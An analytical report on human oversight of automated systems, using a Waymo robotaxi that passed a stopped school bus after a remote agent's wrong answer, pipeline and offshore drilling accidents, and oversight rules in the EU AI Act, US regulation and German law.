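1. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
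2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The robotaxi sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car drove past in the lane next to the robotaxi.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

There was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the robotaxi's question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events, not what prompted the question.

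The NTSB has not yet said what the agent could see, so the reason for the agent's wrong answer is still unclear. If the agent had a clear live view of the flashing lights and the stop arms, the answer was a failure of attention or judgement. If there was only one still image, taken from a poor angle or between flashes, the agent lacked essential information. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and assumed that they were entitled to. The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

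The robotaxi had already stopped, which was the right thing to do. Unless it was blocking something urgent, waiting for a second check would only have briefly delayed an empty car.

Waymo had filed a recall in December 2025 to fix a different failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), held by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before its signals had ended. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software was designed to keep out of the way of buses, so a car that appeared to be blocking one could drive on. In that explanation, no person answered a question wrongly, so correcting the software would not necessarily have prevented the January incident.

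By November 2025, the Austin school district had already documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it would comply. Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request.

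The incidents continued after the software fix. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had reviewed took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. The answer should show whether the agent's mistake in January was unusual.

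Later that month, Waymo announced two more recalls, described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The other covers closed freeway lanes. California had just barred Waymo from its freeways after robotaxis drove into construction zones, and the company suspended freeway service across the country. Neither recall has any reported link to remote agents, but both involve situations that a person at the scene would understand at once.

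### Correct warnings that people overruled

| Case | What the system showed | What people on site knew | Check available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan pipeline | Leak alarms, almost no pressure and a large volume of missing oil | There was a strong smell of oil or gas | Ask someone in Marshall to look | Restart the line twice |
| Ohio blackout | No alarms, because the alarm program had failed | Lines were disconnecting and voltages were unstable | Compare callers' reports with each line's readings | Take no effective action in time |
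| Macondo well | 1,400 psi on a pipe that should have shown zero | The crew had all the test readings | Find out why two connected pipes disagreed | Accept the test |
| Austin school bus | A question about the bus's signals; the agent's view is unknown | The lights were flashing and the stop arms were out | Wait and look again | Answer "No" |

Only the blackout is a clear case of trusting a display too much. In the other three accidents, the equipment gave a correct warning or had already taken the safe action, and people overruled it. This is the opposite of the mistake made by the students who followed wrong advice in the laboratory. Training that lowers trust in software might have helped in Akron, but the staff in Edmonton already distrusted their alarm too much.

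The pipeline case is a slightly less clear example of distrust of automation, because staff disbelieved the software's alarm but believed the same software's sign of column separation, which suited their explanation and allowed them to keep the oil moving.

Missing local context only partly explains the restarts. A report of the smell would probably have prevented them, but the control room staff in Edmonton already had enough data to suspect a rupture. At Macondo, people with full access to the site made the same kind of mistake. In both cases, someone offered a harmless explanation early on, and the group never decided what reading would disprove it.

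It is too early to say whether the Austin agent reasoned this way. An agent who spends a few seconds on a poor image might not have explained anything away.

### Hindsight and the accidents that did not happen

On the night of the accident, the important alarm was one of many. It stands out in the report because readers already know the outcome. In 2010, Enbridge's analysts received an average of between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift. With two shifts a day, and if three calls in five were due to column separation, staff would have accepted that explanation between 700 and 1,800 times a year. It was presumably right nearly every time, since a large spill is hard to miss for long.

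Suppose that one in 1,000 of those calls involved a rupture. With the invented costs in the leak example, calling the site was worthwhile only if the chance of a leak was above about 0.22% (one in 450). One in 1,000 is below that threshold, so the analyst's first answer on Sunday evening was defensible if he knew only that the leak alarm had gone off. The second restart is much harder to defend, because by 5 am on Monday staff had pumped for an hour without restoring the pressure and could not account for most of the oil.

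Investigators can judge decisions more fairly by rules written before an accident than by their own sense of what was obvious. Enbridge's procedures required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff after three signs of a leak. The controller had three within about five minutes of the rupture, so even the first answer was wrong by the company's own standard.

But investigators can also be misled by broken rules. One controller said staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit, so they had presumably broken it on many nights when nothing went wrong. The NTSB took this as evidence of a culture that tolerated breaking procedures. That is a fair criticism of the company, but it does not show how much exceeding the limit raises the risk of a spill. To estimate that, someone would have to compare the nights when staff exceeded the limit with the nights when they kept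 to it.

Investigators also see a biased sample of cases, because they examine the alarm that staff wrongly dismissed and not the hundreds they were right to dismiss. The public record on Waymo includes wrong answers that led to a violation, but not how many questions about school buses the agents answered correctly. One error in 50 answers would call for a very different response from one in 500,000.

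The record of failures depends on where there are cameras or witnesses. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car. A city may have no reports because its robotaxis drive safely or because it has no cameras. Waymo's count of citations has the same weakness, and schools were closed for part of the period since March.

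Koopman expects the NTSB's final report on Waymo to take 12 to 24 months, and he warns against guessing its conclusions. The report may well establish what the agent in Michigan saw. It is less likely to show how often agents' answers have prevented robotaxi mistakes, because the NTSB has no incident to investigate when an agent correctly tells a car to wait.

The same gap affects the choice between trusting people on site and trusting people at a distance. The Michigan spill suggests that a control room should ask for local reports, while Macondo suggests that an engineer on shore should sometimes reject them. If the engineer in Houston had insisted on another test and the crew had found the leak, the well might have needed only an expensive repair, and few people outside BP might have heard about it.

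## Ways to restore context and check readings

The Houston engineer who doubted the Macondo pressure test was on the phone to the rig but didn't pursue his doubts. So a supervisor with a phone line may still not get local information or use it. It helps to decide beforehand what to ask and what to do about each answer.

### A set question for the operator

A supervisor can ask the operator for information the software doesn't measure. When the mud level in a pit rises, the shore team might ask the rig, "Have you moved any mud in the last half hour?" For a fuel tank, a supervisor might ask, "What level did the dipstick show, and when?" An operator who only reads the gauge back adds no information. The supervisor should probably ask before mentioning the computed reading, because an operator who hears it first may just agree with it.

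The procedure also has to cover sites where nobody is on duty. During the Michigan spill, for example, the control room could have called the local 911 dispatchers.

The evidence for set questions is indirect. Participants in the Mars experiment followed less of the bad advice when they could see local conditions, but they saw them on a screen. None of the experiments compared a set question with an open conversation. The main drawback is that a call can distract a driller at a critical moment, so it should go to someone on site who is not running the equipment.

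### A second sensor or observer

A second sensor helps only if it works and is not affected by the same fault as the first. The high-level switch on Tank 912 did not work. A backup that acts only in an emergency can be dead for months before anyone notices, so how often staff test it matters a good deal. If a switch fails once every ten years on average, and staff test it once a year and repair it whenever they find it dead, it will be out of action about 5% of the time. This is because each failure goes undetected for six months on average. Monthly tests reduce the figure to about 0.4%.

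Adding backup sensors has better support than most remedies, because engineers can measure how often sensors fail and accident investigators have repeatedly found that a working backup was missing. But every extra sensor needs maintenance, and drilling companies were already struggling to maintain the ones they had.

A second person can miss the same problems as the first. The National Academies has recommended that software warn drillers when they are losing control of a well, and ideally warn the onshore monitors too. Either can then notice the warning, but neither will be warned if the software misses the problem.

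The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, a second person reviews the first person's decision. In the other, two people judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's answer, so neither influences the other. The paper recommends the principle but doesn't measure how much either form helps. In the flight experiment, a second crew member watching the same screen made no measurable difference. A pair with different information, such as one person at the screen and one at the tank, seems more promising.

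### A deadline for unexplained alarms

A deadline forces staff to stop if they can't explain an alarm in time. It is most useful when they have a reason to keep going, such as oil to deliver.

In the leak example, 1% of alarms were real, continuing through a leak cost 400 units and stopping cost 5. Suppose staff can prove a harmless cause for 80% of false alarms within ten minutes and stop the line for all other alarms. Out of 100,000 alarms, 20,800 remain unexplained and 1,000 of those are real. An unexplained alarm therefore has a nearly 5% chance of being real, well above the 1.25% at which stopping is worthwhile. If ten minutes of pumping into a leak costs 40 units, the expected cost is about 1.44 units per alarm, compared with 4 for always continuing.

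This assumes that staff never explain away a real leak. If they explain away half of them, the expected cost rises to about 3.2. If they explain away more than about 72%, the deadline is worse than never stopping.

The procedure therefore has to define what counts as an explanation. Enbridge had a ten-minute limit in 2010, but "column separation" was accepted as a reason to suspend it. A stricter rule would accept only evidence that could not have been affected by the suspected fault, and would count the ten minutes from the first alarm. Ten minutes of pumping at the rate near the end of the first restart would have put about 66,000 gallons of oil into the broken pipe, compared with about 683,000 gallons over the two restarts.

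The case for a deadline is based on accidents and calculations, not trials. In this example, staff make about 20 needless stops for every useful one, which gives them a reason to look for a way around the rule. Stopping can also be dangerous. Nobody should switch off a ventilator because of an unexplained alarm, so the deadline has to trigger whatever action is safest for that process.

### Authority to stop work

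An operator who sees danger should be able to stop the work without first persuading the supervisor. At Buncefield, the staff beside the tank could not shut two of the three incoming pipelines themselves.

Formal authority to override a system may have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The service's advisers had the right to override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this, according to the EDPS. An operator who expects trouble after a false stop is similarly discouraged from using their authority.

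One person could be allowed to stop the work, with two needed to restart it. This would have been useful at Macondo, where the crew was satisfied with the test and did not want to stop. If going ahead had also required the Houston engineer's agreement, his objection might have led to another test. This judgement is based on one accident, and the drawback is that a cautious person could hold up safe work for hours.

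### Displays that state what the system cannot observe

A screen could have warned staff that Tank 912's level reading had not changed since 3 am although petrol was flowing in, and that the software could not tell whether the gauge was stuck. The warning should appear only when readings conflict, because a permanent notice takes up space and people soon stop reading it.

Philosophers use "defeater" for information that undermines a reason to believe something. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes building defeaters into decision aids. It distinguishes people who don't consult contrary evidence from people who know about it and follow the system anyway. A clearer display should help the first group more than the second.

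The experimental evidence is mixed. Constant reminders of what a model lacked changed how experienced people estimated house prices but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Explanations can even make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their choices were less accurate when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations.

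The EDPS also wants systems to give confidence scores. These scores are useful when the software can detect that a case is difficult. But if the software calculates its confidence from a stuck gauge, the score may be very high because the reading is so steady.

### Limits on how many sites one person watches

Suppose a supervisor watches 30 sites, each of which sends one alert at a random time in an eight-hour shift. If each alert takes ten minutes to handle, the supervisor is busy for five hours of the shift, so a new alert has a 62.5% chance of arriving while they are handling another one. The average wait is a little over eight minutes. With 15 sites, it would be a little over two minutes.

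Real alerts are likely to be worse than this, because a storm or a power failure can affect many sites at once. An organisation should therefore base its limit on the number of sites on the busiest hour it expects, not the average one. The extra staff are expensive and will have little to do on most shifts, so keeping them attentive again becomes a problem. No evidence supports a single limit for every kind of work.

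### Why not check everything?

Damage can continue during a check. Sometimes the supervisor can stop first and check afterwards, as with the robotaxi in Austin, but there is no way to pause the illness of a patient who may have sepsis.

Extra warnings also lead to alarm fatigue, in which people respond less carefully because most alarms are false. Suppose each of 30 sites has 20 sensors, and software compares their readings. If it wrongly reports a mismatch for each sensor once a month, the supervisor gets 20 false warnings a day. If each sensor fails once in ten years, only about one warning in 120 is real. When a supervisor misses a warning under these conditions, the EDPS suggests asking why the system allowed so many alerts instead of why the person failed to act.

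Operators may also pay less attention if they know somebody else is checking. Suppose an operator working alone misses 10% of problems, and a remote supervisor catches 30% of whatever the operator misses. If the operator starts to miss 15% because of the additional check, the two together miss 10.5%, slightly more than the operator missed alone. Whether operators' attention drops this much is unknown.

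### Where to spend limited checks

A check is worth more when the reading is likely to be wrong, when the check would reveal the error in time, and when acting on it would prevent a large loss. Multiplying these together and dividing by the time the check takes gives its value per minute. The numbers here are invented:

| Reading and check | Chance the reading is wrong | Chance the check reveals it | Loss avoided | Minutes | Value per minute |
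|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling tank, gauge has stuck before: ask the operator to use a dipstick | 2% | 90% | 400 | 10 | 0.72 |
| The same at an unstaffed site: send someone | 2% | 90% | 400 | 60 | 0.12 |
| Filling tank, reliable gauge: ask the operator to use a dipstick | 0.05% | 90% | 400 | 10 | 0.018 |
| Tank at rest, gauge has stuck before: ask the operator to use a dipstick | 2% | 90% | 5 | 10 | 0.009 |
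| Filling tank, gauge has stuck before: look at a second screen that uses the same gauge | 2% | 0% | 400 | 1 | 0 |

The supervisor should work down the list until time runs out. Sending someone on an hour's trip to check a suspect gauge is a better use of time than asking about six reliable ones. Checking the second screen takes only a minute, but it will not reveal a stuck gauge.

The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate. Repair records and recent changes to the equipment are good places to start. Timing also matters, because a stuck gauge is more dangerous when the tank is filling. On the night of the Buncefield explosion, the gauge on Tank 912 froze while the tank was filling. A single check at a random time of day would have had about a 10% chance of falling between the gauge freezing and the tank becoming full. A check every two hours during filling would have been certain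 to fall in that period, though possibly only 20 minutes before the tank was full.

Some checks should still be random and include readings that look normal. If staff check only the gauges they already distrust, they will never discover that a trusted one is wrong. Suppose that one in 200 of the trusted readings is wrong and that a check always reveals it. Checking ten trusted readings at random each week would give about a 93% chance of finding at least one error within a year, compared with about 23% for one check a week.

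The EDPS discusses sampling for offices that make too many automated decisions to review each one. It warns that reviewers often find an error only after it has done harm, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no protection. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the findings to correct the system. Random checks are therefore better for learning how far to trust a reading than for preventing the next accident. Planted errors, like the fictional weapons that some airport scanners show their operators, test the operator's attention but can't reveal a real fault in the equipment.

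### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). It is unusual for a law in naming automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on a system, and it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

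Awareness is a weak remedy, because the warnings in the flight experiments achieved little. Article 14's duty about the system's capacities and limits is more useful, because it could lead a developer to tell supervisors what the system cannot observe. But the article doesn't require that supervisors have a way to find out the missing facts, such as calling someone on site.

Article 14 requires verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The two people must verify the match separately, but both could use the same blurred image.

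The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include a direct line to the operator, but the article does not mention one. The organisation must also keep any automatic system logs under its control for at least six months. These logs are useful for studying overrides if they record what the supervisor saw.

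None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, set new dates, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives as follows:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices

Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

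The Omnibus also took industrial machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery rules, so a remote supervisor of factory robots may get similar protection there.

The EDPS paper goes further than the Act, although it is guidance and does not interpret the law. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the job. It also recommends that organisations allow enough time for review. The information condition comes closest to securing local context, but the paper describes it as information needed to evaluate the system's decisions, which an organisation could read as more data from the system itself.

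### US rules for pipelines and offshore wells

The US rule for oil pipeline control rooms is more specific. It uses "operator" for the company that runs the pipeline and "controller" for the person at the screen. In its answers to companies' questions, the regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), says the rule applies wherever the control room is, even in a different state from the pipeline (PHMSA, 2018).

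The eCFR's *Control room management*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, contains several requirements that bear directly on local context:

- Field staff must contact the control room in an emergency, and when they make changes that affect its work.
- When a company adds or moves field equipment, it must check that the screen matches the equipment.
- Every month, it must identify safety-related measuring points that have given false alarms, had their alarms suppressed, or shown manually entered values for too long.
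- Controllers must train with the other people they would work with in an emergency.
- At least once a year, the company must check that each controller has enough time to analyse and respond to alarms.

The company must also define the role of anyone who can direct or overrule a controller. This requirement addresses the confusion over the analyst's role in Edmonton. Regulators published the first version of the rule before the Michigan spill, but companies had until 2011 to get their procedures ready.

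This is the strongest of these rules on local context, but although it requires field staff to call the control room, it doesn't explicitly require controllers to call the field about an unexplained alarm. The duty to call applies only to field staff, so it would not have covered residents of Marshall who smelled oil. The rule also doesn't set a deadline for stopping the line or a maximum number of pipelines per controller.

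The offshore rule requires less than was first proposed. The draft in the National Academies' *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Relevant Real-Time Monitoring Provisions* would have required qualified people on shore to monitor the data and stay "in continuous contact with rig personnel during operations". The version adopted in 2016 called for companies to have a plan covering the qualifications of onshore staff and how they would communicate with the rig, according to *Best Practices for Real Time Monitoring of Offshore Well Construction* (2023) from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling.

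The later text, in FindLaw's *What are the real-time monitoring requirements?*, no longer requires the monitors to be on shore. For certain higher-risk wells, such as those with a blowout preventer on the seabed, companies must transmit data on the blowout preventer's controls, the drilling fluid and conditions down the well. They must also have "the capability to monitor" the data with qualified staff, and a plan for communicating with the rig and responding if the connection fails. The changes BSEE (2026) proposed in February are to other sections of the well control rules.

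Onshore monitors of exploratory drilling in the Arctic must be able to contact the rig during operations, according to FindLaw's *What are the real-time monitoring requirements for Arctic OCS exploratory drilling operations?*. The general rule also provides for contact, through the communication plan, but neither rule specifies what the monitors must learn from the crew. A company could comply fully even if its onshore engineers did not know that the crew had just pumped 30 barrels out of a pit.

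### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch it off or approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

If the vehicle can't continue on its own, the law requires it to propose a manoeuvre and send data that let the supervisor assess the situation. This is better than only requiring somebody to be on duty, because it gives the supervisor information about the scene on which to base an approval. The vehicle must also refuse any instruction that would endanger people, and stop safely instead. That protects against some of the supervisor's mistakes, but only when the vehicle detects the danger. All the supervisor's data may still come from the vehicle's own sensors, so a camera with a blocked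 view can mislead both the supervisor and the vehicle.

The supervisor must also contact the passengers when the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop. Passengers can describe things the cameras have missed, so they are a source of local context, although the law does not describe them that way. This source is unavailable when the vehicle is empty, as the robotaxi that passed the school bus in Austin was.
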